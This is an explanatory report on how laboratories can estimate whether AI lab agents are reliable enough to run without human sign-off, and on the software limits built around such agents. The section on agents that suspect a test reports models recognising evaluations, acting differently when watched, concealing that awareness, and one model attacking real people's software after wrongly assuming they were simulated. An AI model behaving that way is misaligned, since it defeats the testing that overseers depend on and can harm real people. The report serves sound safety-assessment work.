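Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, has since come close to the 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58).

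These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do where the company operates, because the difference is large and injuries are common enough to count. Waymo does not make the same claim about deaths alone because its cars have not driven far enough. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would barely distinguish Waymo's cars from average drivers.

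The mileage is also weak evidence about conditions the cars have not faced. The analysis covers only surface streets, not freeways, and includes no appreciable snow. It combines many versions of Waymo's software because dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for each. Waymo approves a new version using a safety case and treats the crash record as a later check on that process.

An average can also hide differences between places. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. In Waymo's own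 analysis, which includes more miles and counts injuries instead of police-reportable crashes, the Austin rate is 84 percent below the human one. A laboratory with only a few hundred runs on one instrument could see results as unstable as the early ones from Austin.

Showing that dangerous errors are rare is harder for laboratories than for Waymo, because laboratories have no human error rate per run to compare with and may not have a good proxy for their worst errors. Serious injuries are a reasonable guide to the risk of road deaths, since both usually come from the same kinds of crash, but wasted plates are a poor guide to whether an agent will inactivate a virus properly.

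Waymo also collected most of this evidence after it began carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock had expected some uncertainty to remain when driverless cars went on sale, and recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. Laboratories will probably also have to permit some unsupervised work before they know how rare the worst errors are.

### Runs that fail together

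The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but an agent's runs often share a plan, a database or a mistaken belief. If an agent misreads a virus's name at the start of a campaign, it may repeat the error in every later run.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several reasons why software failures cluster. A program may keep receiving similar inputs that it handles badly. An early failure may corrupt its stored information and make later failures more likely, or its surroundings may become steadily more difficult. All of these could happen in a laboratory. For example, an agent that wrongly records a sample as inactivated may rely on that record for weeks.

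The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose the cloud laboratory's 120,000 clean runs consist of 1,200 campaigns of 100 runs each. Some campaigns start from a flawed assumption, and within a flawed campaign each run has a chance *r* of containing a dangerous error. The test will expose a flawed campaign with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>100</sup>, so the number of independent runs that would give the same bound is

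*n*<sub>eff</sub> = 1,200 × [1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>100</sup>] / *r*

| Chance of an error in each run of a flawed campaign | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1% | 76,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10% | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 100% | 1,200 | 1 in 400 |

If a flaw affects every run in its campaign, the laboratory has tested only 1,200 assumptions, and six years of error-free work support a limit 100 times looser than the one it needs. The laboratory would learn more from many short campaigns on different problems than from a few long ones.

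Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence between runs is sometimes harmless but sometimes makes a system look safer than the evidence justifies. They also found cases where a clean record gave less confidence than a record with a few failures. This may be because scattered failures suggest that errors occur singly, while a clean record could come from either a safe system or one whose errors arrive in rare clusters.

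AutoDNA's storage cycle is an extreme example, because it took 11,382 hardware operations but tested only a few of the agents' decisions. The operations all came from one cycle, with one goal, one set of materials and one group of agents. Many also repeated the same few instructions, so a mistake in one instruction could have caused hundreds of wrong operations. Even if every operation had been correct, it would be wrong to apply the rule of three to the total and conclude that errors occur in at most about 1 in 3,800 operations, or in at most about 1 in 38 runs of a 100-step procedure.

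If the whole cycle counts as one clean run, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the failure rate. The agents could fail in 19 cycles out of 20 and still have a 5 percent chance of succeeding the first time.

### Tests that do not match real work

A test predicts an agent's error rate only if the test tasks resemble the agent's later work. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers have no dependable way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

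Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 runs with pathogens and never makes one in other work. If 1 percent of its test runs involve pathogens, its overall rate is 1 in 100,000, which is within the cloud laboratory's limit. If customers then send in more infectious samples and the share rises to 20 percent, the overall rate becomes 1 in 5,000, eight times the limit, even though the agent has not changed. The original test might not have detected the danger, because it would have included only 1,200 pathogen runs, and the agent had a 30 percent chance of completing them all without a dangerous error.

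Counting each kind of work separately is the obvious remedy, but it leaves fewer runs as evidence for each kind. If the cloud laboratory split its runs evenly among 50 kinds of work, a year without errors would show only that the error rate for each kind was below about 1 in 130.

It is better to focus the test on work that could cause harm. If only 5 percent of the cloud laboratory's runs involve anything hazardous, the agent could make a dangerous error in 1 of every 2,000 hazardous runs and still meet the overall limit. The laboratory would then need 6,000 hazardous runs without a dangerous error. Ordinary work would still take six years to produce that many, but deliberately setting up 6,000 trials is much more manageable than setting up 120,000. The laboratory would need to be sure that the other 95 percent of runs were harmless, even when an agent picked up the wrong tube.

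### Errors that nobody notices

If a laboratory notices only a fraction *d* of dangerous errors, the bound after a clean test rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*d* × *n*). If the cloud laboratory noticed 60 percent of them, it would need ten years to complete 200,000 apparently clean runs, instead of the 120,000 runs it would need if it noticed every error.

The same correction applies to Ginkgo's plates. If staff noticed only half of the flawed designs, the upper bound on the rate of flaws would be about 2.6 percent instead of 1.3 percent.

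No number of clean runs can show that an error is rare if the laboratory would never notice it. For example, if nobody checks whether an inactivation step lasted long enough, *d* is zero for that error.

### Agents that change during the test

Counting error-free runs together also assumes that the agent stays the same throughout. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained model, or one moved to a substantially different environment, as having a new and unknown failure rate. On that view, a major model update returns the count to zero. If the cloud laboratory updated its model every three months, each version would complete about 5,000 runs, and an error-free record would give a bound of only 1 in 1,700. No version would be in use long enough to show that it met the limit of 1 in 40,000.

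The laboratory could instead combine the runs of all versions, as Waymo does with its miles. If 115,000 clean runs came from older versions and 5,000 from the newest, the combined record would just meet the limit. But if the latest update introduced a dangerous error in 1 of every 5,000 runs, eight times the limit, the new version would still have a 37 percent chance of completing its three months without a dangerous error. The combined record would then show no dangerous errors.

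Fixing an error creates the same difficulty. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, note that if a driverless car caused a death during testing, the resulting redesign could make the earlier data on deaths obsolete. Littlewood and Strigini write that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make software, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the software for a long time afterwards. A laboratory that corrects an agent's instructions after a dangerous error should not just delete the error from the record and keep all the clean runs.

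Freezing the model for the whole test would keep the count valid, but a test that began now would not end until late 2032, and the approval would apply only to a model from 2026. Newer models might make far fewer errors by then, but the laboratory would have no comparable record for any of them.

Evidence about the whole laboratory may stay valid longer than evidence about its agent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assuming a constant failure rate can still be a reasonable first approximation if simple safety systems, which do not change when the model does, prevent most accidents. They caution that an updated model may make different errors, which the safety systems would have to stop.

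## What other evidence can make up for too few trials?

The hypothetical cloud laboratory would need 120,000 error-free runs, or six years of work, to show from its record alone that its agent makes a dangerous error in at most 1 in 40,000 runs. Other evidence, such as how the agent did in simulations and what software checks its plans, can shorten the test if that evidence is sound.

### Starting from a partial belief

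Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which states how likely each possible error rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. Few people can justify a complete prior. Zhao and colleagues warn that when a test produces few or no failures, the details an assessor invents to complete the prior can determine the answer.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the error rate is at most one in a million. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favorable result.

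Suppose the assessor has confidence *t* that the error rate is at most *e*, and the highest acceptable rate is *p*. An agent with error rate *x* has a chance of (1 − *x*)<sup>*n*</sup> of completing *n* runs without a dangerous error. The worst prior puts all of *t* at *e* itself, because that is the good agent least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − *t* just above *p*, because that is the bad agent most likely to pass. After *n* clean runs, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is therefore at least

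*t*(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*t*(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

If the cloud laboratory starts with *t* = 0.9 and *e* = 1 in a million, it reaches 95 percent confidence in its limit of 1 in 40,000 after about 31,000 clean runs, which would take 19 months.

The laboratory starts with odds of 9 to 1 that its agent is good enough, and it needs odds of 19 to 1. An agent at *e* has a 97 percent chance of completing 31,000 runs without a dangerous error, and an agent just over the limit has a 46 percent chance. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.1, which is just enough. Most of the final confidence still comes from the starting belief, because an agent just over the limit would pass this test almost half the time.

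| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 40,000 | Time at 20,000 runs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | None |
| 90% | 31,000 | 19 months |
| 80% | 65,000 | 3 years |
| 50% | 123,000 | 6 years |
| 10% | 214,000 | 11 years |

Zhao and colleagues found a similar spread for driverless cars. An assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as humans. The ordinary method requires 275 million miles, and an assessor with 10 percent confidence would need 476 million. No number of miles without a death, or runs without a failure, can support a limit stricter than *e*, because the assessor claimed no knowledge of rates below it.

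A single dangerous error would greatly weaken the case for the agent, because such an error is much less likely from an agent as good as the laboratory hoped than from a bad one. If a good agent's rate of dangerous errors could be as low as one in a billion, a test with one error would need about 435,000 runs, or 22 years, compared with 190,000 runs under the ordinary method.

The method can also carry evidence over from one version of an agent to the next. Suppose the laboratory updates the model after its 31,000 clean runs. It needs about 8,700 more clean runs if it is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, but about 80,000 if it is only 80 percent confident, because the old version's record cannot reduce the doubt about the update. A laboratory that updated its model every three months would get only 5,000 runs from each version, too few in either case.

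### What could justify the belief?

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *t* on simulations, on checks of the safety subsystems, and on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved as reliable as hoped. The last of these means that a laboratory with 90 percent confidence should be able to point to about ten comparable agents, nine of which turned out to make a dangerous error at most once in a million runs. Nobody has such a record for language-model agents, and showing that rate for even one would take 3 million runs without a dangerous error.

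The simple software around an agent could provide a better reason for a strong prior. Zhao and colleagues justify theirs for driverless cars partly by citing backup systems that use no machine learning and perform simple actions, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. A laboratory could write a filter that rejects any plan to move a sample out of containment before a validated inactivation step has finished. Engineers could check the filter line by line, and the prior would then apply to the agent and filter together.

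However, the laboratory must not count the same protection twice. When it set its limit of 1 in 40,000, it assumed that its enclosures and interlocks stop 49 out of 50 dangerous errors. It can't also use those safeguards as evidence that errors are rare, so the filter would have to be a protection in addition to them.

Much of the prior will still depend on judgment. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for questioning experts, which US nuclear risk assessments have used. One method is to show experts several possible test results and ask how surprised they would be by each. This makes their judgment easier to examine, but it could still be wrong. If some experts said 80 percent and others 90 percent, the laboratory should plan for the longer of the two resulting tests, which would take twice as long as the other. For a language model with no verified filter, even 50 percent confidence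 in a rate of one in a million would be hard to defend today.

### Records that leave out the kind of error

A cautious method can still give an overconfident answer if the records are not detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad showed this in 2026 for a driverless car's safety monitor, which watches the driving software and either allows its next action or intervenes. The monitor can intervene when it should not, or fail to intervene when it should. Some logs record which error occurred, while others record only that there was an error.

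Leaving the type of error out of the log makes no difference if the monitor makes no errors, but it can make a large difference after a single error. Suppose the assessor believes that the monitor's total error rate is probably tiny but has no evidence about each type separately. After one error, enough further clean decisions will restore 95 percent confidence if the log omits the error's type, but no number of them will if the log includes it.

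The reason is that the assessor's belief allows that a good monitor might practically never make one of the two errors. If that error occurs, it is almost conclusive evidence under the worst prior that the monitor is bad. The coarse log doesn't record which error occurred, so a calculation based on it leaves out this possibility. Recovery is possible with evidence that even good monitors sometimes make each error, but in one of Salako and Muhammad's examples it took about 1,000 times as many clean decisions as the calculation from the coarse log indicated.

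A laboratory's plan-checking software can err by holding a harmless plan or releasing a dangerous one. If the log records both as "checker error", the laboratory should calculate its confidence for every possible split of the logged errors between the two types and use the lowest result. Recording the type of each error from the start would be much easier.

A prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The 31,000-run calculation supports a claim about the agent's error rate, so a laboratory that wanted to know its chance of getting through next year without a dangerous error would have to find the worst prior for that question.

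### Simulations and deliberate faults

A digital twin is a software model of a laboratory, including its instruments, containers and volumes. An agent can run its commands in the twin thousands of times without moving anything real, either for testing or as a live check on each plan. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues, about 500 for every mile on the road.

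A digital twin can only reveal problems that its builders included, so even a million clean simulated runs provide no evidence about hazards they left out. A twin that tracked volumes would have caught both flawed plates in the Ginkgo experiment. It would probably have missed the inactive antibiotic that spoiled one of ProtoPilot's experiments, because few people would think to model that.

A laboratory can get some idea of how much its digital twin misses by replaying past failures in it. If the twin reproduced 40 out of 50, at least a fifth of the known kinds of failure would need testing some other way. Simulations without failures could also help justify the prior, but the laboratory should not then count them again as runs.

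Laboratories can deliberately introduce faults to test how an agent copes when something goes wrong. Pan and colleagues compare this to accelerated hardware tests, in which engineers apply extra stress so that failures appear sooner. A laboratory could mislabel a tube, disconnect a sensor or give the agent a false stock level, using only harmless materials.

Suppose one run in 2,000 involves a mislabelled tube. The laboratory sets up 600 trials with mislabelled tubes, and the agent handles all of them safely. By the rule of three, it mishandles at most 1 in 200 such tubes, so mislabelling causes a dangerous error in at most 1 in 400,000 runs. The laboratory would take 60 years to encounter 600 mislabelled tubes in ordinary work.

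This result depends on knowing how often tubes are mislabelled, which laboratories may not record. If the true figure were one run in 100, the bound would be only 1 in 20,000. The trials also test only one fault at a time. An agent that copes well with a mislabelled tube or a failed sensor alone might fail when both occur together.

### Testing the hazardous tasks more often

Another way to save time is importance sampling, which means testing hazardous tasks far more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Suppose 95 percent of the cloud laboratory's runs are harmless whatever the agent does, 4.9 percent are familiar hazardous tasks and 0.1 percent are unusual hazardous tasks, such as inactivating a virus in an unfamiliar liquid. The laboratory sets up 10,000 trials, all on hazardous tasks.

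| Task | Share of real runs | Trials | Dangerous errors | 95% upper bound in these trials | Contribution to the overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hazardous | 4.9% | 8,000 | 0 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 54,000 |
| Unusual hazardous | 0.1% | 2,000 | 4 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 220,000 |

The laboratory multiplies each task's bound from the trials by that task's share of real runs, then adds the two results. The total is an overall bound of about 1 in 44,000, which meets the limit of 1 in 40,000 after only 10,000 trials. Because the total combines two separate 95 percent bounds, it is guaranteed to hold with only 90 percent confidence.

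The trials also show that the agent made a dangerous error in 1 of every 500 unusual tasks, a weakness that ordinary work would have hidden. An ordinary sample of 10,000 runs would include only about ten of these tasks, and the agent would have a 98 percent chance of completing them all safely.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of each task type's share of the work. If unusual tasks rose from 0.1 to 2 percent of the work, they would produce about one dangerous error in 25,000 runs, and the agent would no longer meet the limit. The calculation also leaves out any hazardous task that nobody thought to include, however badly the agent handles it. In this example, the laboratory should keep unusual tasks out of the agent's operating envelope.

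### Warnings from less serious events

A laboratory can also learn from runs that nearly went wrong. Suppose a heat treatment must last at least 30 minutes to kill a virus, and the agent usually plans for much longer. Of 20,000 plans, 200 exceed the minimum by less than 10 minutes, and 20 by less than 5. If the count drops tenfold again with the next 5 minutes, about 2 plans in 20,000 would fall below the minimum. That is 1 in 10,000, four times the laboratory's limit, and the pattern would be a warning even if no plan had yet been too short.

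This kind of extrapolation works best as a warning. It assumes that the worst errors are more extreme versions of ordinary variation, and many of an agent's errors are not. GPT-5's faulty unit conversion made its volumes wrong by a factor of a thousand, with no smaller errors leading up to it. An agent that confuses two viruses may choose the treatment time that is correct for the other virus.

Near misses, in which a person or a safeguard stops an error in time, are useful because they are more common than accidents. If there were 100 near misses for every dangerous error, an agent at the cloud laboratory's limit would have about 50 near misses a year but only one dangerous error every two years. A laboratory could notice a change in the near-miss rate within months.

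But recorded near misses can also fall because people fail to step in when they should. Developers of driverless cars count how often a human driver has to take over, and Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat this count as a measure of safety. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and fail to take over when they should. A company that wants a better number also has a reason to discourage takeovers. Similarly, if a laboratory's staff stopped 40 runs last year and 20 this year, the agent might have improved or the staff might have stopped paying attention. Planting known errors, as with reviewers, would help to distinguish between the two.

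Near misses are more useful if the laboratory separately estimates how often the agent gets into a dangerous situation and how often such a situation ends in harm. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) does this for an underwater robot that turns valves. It estimates the first from ordinary data, because robots enter unsafe states fairly often, and the second with conservative Bayesian inference, because usable data on catastrophes is rare.

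### Letting the agent plan while people decide

In shadow operation, the agent receives the same requests as the scientists and writes its own plans, but the laboratory carries out only the scientists' plans, so nobody is exposed to the agent's mistakes. The requests are real, with their missing details and ambiguous names. Comparing the two sets of plans also gives the laboratory an error rate for its own scientists, which it otherwise lacks.

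Shadow operation can also reduce the time needed for checking. Suppose the scientist and the agent agree on every safety step in 95 percent of 20,000 runs. A biosafety specialist who spent ten minutes on each of the remaining 1,000 would need about 170 hours, compared with more than 3,300 for all 20,000. The specialist should still read a sample of the plans that agree, because the scientist and the agent may have followed the same faulty protocol. The scientist should also write each plan before seeing the agent's.

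The main weakness of shadow operation is that the agent never has to deal with the results of its own decisions. After each run, it sees the results of the scientist's plan and continues from there. If the agent would have contaminated a sample in the first run and then misread the result, shadow operation would reveal the contamination but not the misreading. Shadow operation also provides no evidence about how the agent responds to a jammed robot or a broken tube during its own experiment.

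Early supervised runs partly make up for too few trials, but stopping a run makes it harder to know what would have happened. Similarly, Salako and Muhammad note that if a car's monitor brakes and the car hits nothing, that does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers can reconstruct the missing outcome in a simulation, though the answer depends on the model. A laboratory can also repeat the stopped run with harmless dye in place of the virus and see where the dye ends up.

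### Agents that suspect a test

All these tests assume that an agent behaves the same way during a test as in ordinary work. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published evidence that this assumption is becoming harder to rely on. In 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

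An agent can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting differently. But if the cloud laboratory's agent were extra careful whenever it considered this, and it did so in 96 percent of 120,000 clean test runs, only 4,800 runs would reflect its ordinary behavior. Those would support a limit of just 1 in 1,600.

Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic said little or nothing about whether the model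 behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

How suspecting a test affects an agent's accidental errors probably depends on their cause. An agent that does not know that two viruses have similar names will confuse them whether or not it suspects a test, but one that usually skips a final check might perform it when it thinks someone is watching. Tests may therefore reveal gaps in an agent's knowledge more reliably than they reveal carelessness.

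An agent that suspects a test may also take more risks because it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people's software during an AISI cybersecurity test. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. An agent that has practiced in a digital twin could likewise mistake a real pathogen for a simulated one. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation, so a laboratory should count a dangerous error in its twin whatever the agent believed.

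Asking the agent whether it suspects a test is unreliable. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in earlier AISI testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Shadow operation is harder to recognize than most tests because the requests are real. The laboratory could make it even harder to distinguish from supervised runs by giving the agent the same instructions in both and not telling it which plans the robots will carry out.

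### Combining the evidence

Each source of evidence covers some of the gaps in the others, and a safety case sets out how they fit together. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. They build a safety case from claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the assessor divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one. The assessor also looks for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it.

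The cloud laboratory might claim that its agent can inactivate one virus without human sign-off, in volumes of up to a milliliter. Part of the safety case could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a dangerous error in at most 1 in 40,000 runs | Weighted trials, shadow operation and supervised runs | The agent was more careful because it suspected a test |
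| It copes with faulty labels and instruments | Deliberate faults | Two faults occur together |
| The safeguards stop 49 out of 50 dangerous errors | Planted errors | The agent and a safeguard rely on the same database |
| Staff would discover a dangerous error | Checks of the logs against a list of safety steps | The list leaves out a step |

Writing out the defeaters shows where more evidence would help most. For example, two safeguards that share a database might fail together. Another 10,000 clean runs would do little to remove that doubt, but giving one safeguard its own sensor might remove it entirely.

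Doubts about individual claims can add up. If the laboratory is 95 percent confident in each of these four claims, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80 percent. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating overall confidence as a research topic, and say that assessors often have to judge whether the remaining doubts are significant. A safety case can let other people see that judgment but can't replace it with a number.

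A common objection is that a laboratory can use a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. The laboratory that wants to drop sign-off usually writes the case, chooses the evidence and decides which doubts matter. In conservative Bayesian inference, for example, if the assessor starts with 95 percent confidence instead of 90 percent, the required number of clean runs falls from 31,000 to zero, yet the calculation still looks rigorous.

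Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the possible sources of doubt and suggest developing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. Someone who gains nothing from the approval should write the laboratory's counter-case, with access to the failed runs and rejected plans as well as the successes. Before the trials, the laboratory should also set its starting belief and write down which results would make it keep human sign-off. A determined manager could still ignore the answer, but these steps would make it much harder to change the standard after seeing the results.

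## Can limits built around the agent lower the reliability asked of it?

Better safeguards let a laboratory accept a less reliable agent. A safeguard can be much simpler than the agent, which makes it much easier to test. In the best case, one good extra safeguard would shorten the hypothetical cloud laboratory's test of its agent from six years to about three weeks. If a tenth of the agent's dangerous errors also got past the safeguard, the test would take about eight months.

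### The agent proposes and simpler software decides

In this design, the agent can write any plan but cannot carry one out. It sends a request to ordinary software with fixed rules, which either passes the request to the instruments or refuses it. The rules take no account of the agent's reasons, so a fluent explanation cannot get a bad plan through. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as separating the agent's freedom to write code from its authority to run it.

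| Limit | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | A plan with missing or impossible entries, as at Ginkgo | A valid plan for the wrong experiment |
| Approved-method list | A procedure that staff have not tested | An approved method used on the wrong sample |
| Limits on volume, temperature or speed | A single value out of range | Several permitted values that are dangerous together |
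| Simulation before execution | Collisions, missing plates and overfilled wells | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Interlock | A dangerous physical state, such as an open door while an ultraviolet lamp is on | Hazards that its sensor cannot detect |
| Emergency stop | Further actions once someone notices a problem | Harm done before then, and sometimes the action under way |

Setting even a simple limit requires some knowledge of the work. The simulation in *PRISM* (2026) ends an experiment when a robot hits something or reaches for a plate that is not there, but it has to ignore intended contact, such as a gripper picking up a plate.

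The limits are useful only if the agent cannot get around them. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) describes an agent that runs on its own computer, with no direct access to the instruments. It leaves requests in a shared folder, and software checks that every number is within its permitted range and that no other job is running. The agent may read the control code, but a person has to approve any change to it. Wang and colleagues gave the agent no connection at all to the oven that supplies atoms to their experiment, so no mistake in the agent's code can turn it on. A biology laboratory could similarly keep the agent's robots inside a sealed cabinet, where they cannot reach an open bench.

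Simple checks are also quick to test, although the number of tests can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *APEXA* (2026), an agent system for experiments with intense X-rays, puts five fixed checks between the agent and the motors, including limits on position and speed. In 50 adversarial scenarios run with each of four language models, none of the 200 unsafe commands reached the simulated motor controller. But fixed code gives the same answer to the same command whichever model sends it, so this was closer to 50 tests than 200. By the rule of three, 50 tests without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 6 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for 200 tests.

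### One approval and 465 tool calls

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues reported how such limits worked on a real instrument in Toronto. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 5, ran a machine that separates the ingredients of a mixture and identifies them by mass. People had hand-prepared a plate with 24 versions of a dye-making reaction and four controls. The agent chose which well to measure next, interpreted the result and decided whether to repeat the measurement.

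A researcher approved the campaign's objective, measure of success, method, injection volume, the wells the agent could use and the maximum number of injections. The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch before the agent could submit anything. After that, the agent needed no further sign-off.

For each request, software on the laboratory's server first checked the switch, the emergency stop, the campaign limits and the method. A database service then confirmed that the sample existed and created a record for the measurement. Software on the instrument's computer checked that nobody else was using the instrument, that the method was on the approved list and that the queue had room. Finally, the system checked the instrument's status to catch any run that had failed to start.

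The agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests, all in the first 52 minutes. Three repeated an identical call, and three would have queued a well that was already waiting. Two would have set up the same campaign again, and two conflicted with another user of the instrument. One arrived when the queue was full, and one came before the researcher had turned on the switch. The agent received an explanation each time and changed its approach.

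The agent went at most 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, and in that time it submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results. Its ranking of the reactions matched that of a conventional analysis, and three chemists agreed with its identification of the product.

The campaign is good evidence that an agent can work productively inside limits, but weak evidence that the limits prevent harm. The refusals mostly prevented duplicate work and scheduling conflicts. The agent never requested an unapproved method or exceeded its injection limit, so the campaign did not test those two checks. Even if all 13 unattended submissions could have gone dangerously wrong, a clean record would show only that the error rate was below about 21 percent.

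People also changed a limit without going through the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, and another 12 took place outside it and did not count toward the limit. A few extra injections hardly matter for safety, but someone could use the same shortcut to raise a temperature limit, and the software would enforce the wrong number just as strictly.

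Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. It is designed to block new submissions and keep the agent from resuming, but an injection already under way continues. That is acceptable when the injection involves only a fraction of a microliter of sample. A laboratory with heaters and centrifuges would need a stop that also brings the equipment to a safe state, and would need to test it during real runs.

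Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical". They control which actions reach the instrument but do not screen for hazardous experiments. If someone had put an explosive mixture in a registered well and included it in the approved campaign, the agent's request to inject it could have passed every check. The team suggests adding an agent that assesses chemical hazards before a person approves the limits.

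The limit also seemed to affect how the agent worked. When the team replayed the experiment with stored data and a limit of 28 injections, enough for every well, the agent went through the plate in order and reached the best reaction on its 21st injection. Under tighter limits, it typically did so by about the seventh. The team tried the limit of 28 only once, but the difference is a reason to test an agent under the limits it will have in ordinary work.

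### Three other designs and their tests

*Safe-SDL*, Google's VERID, and the trapped-ion system that Wang and colleagues built each put different limits around an agent. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) describe VERID, which Google released in October, in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*.

| System | What it enforces | How its developers tested it | What the tests leave open |
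|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe-SDL* | Limits on the laboratory's physical state, with simulation and real-time correction | No trial of its own | Whether the whole design works on real equipment |
| VERID | Limits on volumes, positions and chemical combinations | Three case studies with food dye and water | Chemical and biological hazards |
| Trapped-ion system | Limits on each device, with human permission for sensitive actions | 1,932 scripts and about 250 other tests | Whether an experiment makes sense |

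*Safe-SDL* has the most ambitious mathematics. It uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive when the laboratory is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The software allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ sets how quickly the laboratory may approach the edge. For an oven with a ceiling of 200 °C, *h* is 200 minus the temperature, so the oven may heat up by at most γ × (200 − temperature) degrees a minute. If γ is 0.1, that is 10 degrees a minute at 100 °C, 1 degree at 190 °C and nothing at 200 °C. When the agent asks for faster heating, the software substitutes the closest permitted command.

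The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the oven and enough control over it. If a chemical reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, no permitted command will keep the temperature down. *Safe-SDL* therefore simulates each action first. In its example, an agent proposes adding all of a catalyst at once, and the simulation predicts a dangerous jump in temperature. The software blocks the action, and the agent revises its plan, adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes instead.

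*Safe-SDL* left deployment results to future versions. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, still lists safety statistics as pending. The team plans to measure how often the software stops hazardous actions, how often it blocks normal ones, and how long it takes to reach a safe state after a failure. They also warn that an accident-free record means little without a count of the hazardous actions the system faced.

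VERID keeps a running model of every container, pipette tip and liquid level. The software tries each set of commands on a copy of the model, then checks them again just before the robots carry them out, in case something has changed. In one case study, it blocked a command to lower eight pipette tips, which spanned 72 millimeters, into a trough 71.2 millimeters long. The agent used seven tips instead.

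The simulation also passed a procedure that did not work. The agent was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each of 11 steps, but the pipettes were working at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled. For three of the four dyes, each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.5 per step, the final well would be about 24 times as concentrated as planned. With a dye, this only spoils a measurement, but if the agent were diluting a virus to a safe level, staff could handle a dangerous sample believing it was harmless. The agent noticed the poor dilution and suspected weak mixing, but a person found the full cause by watching the video.

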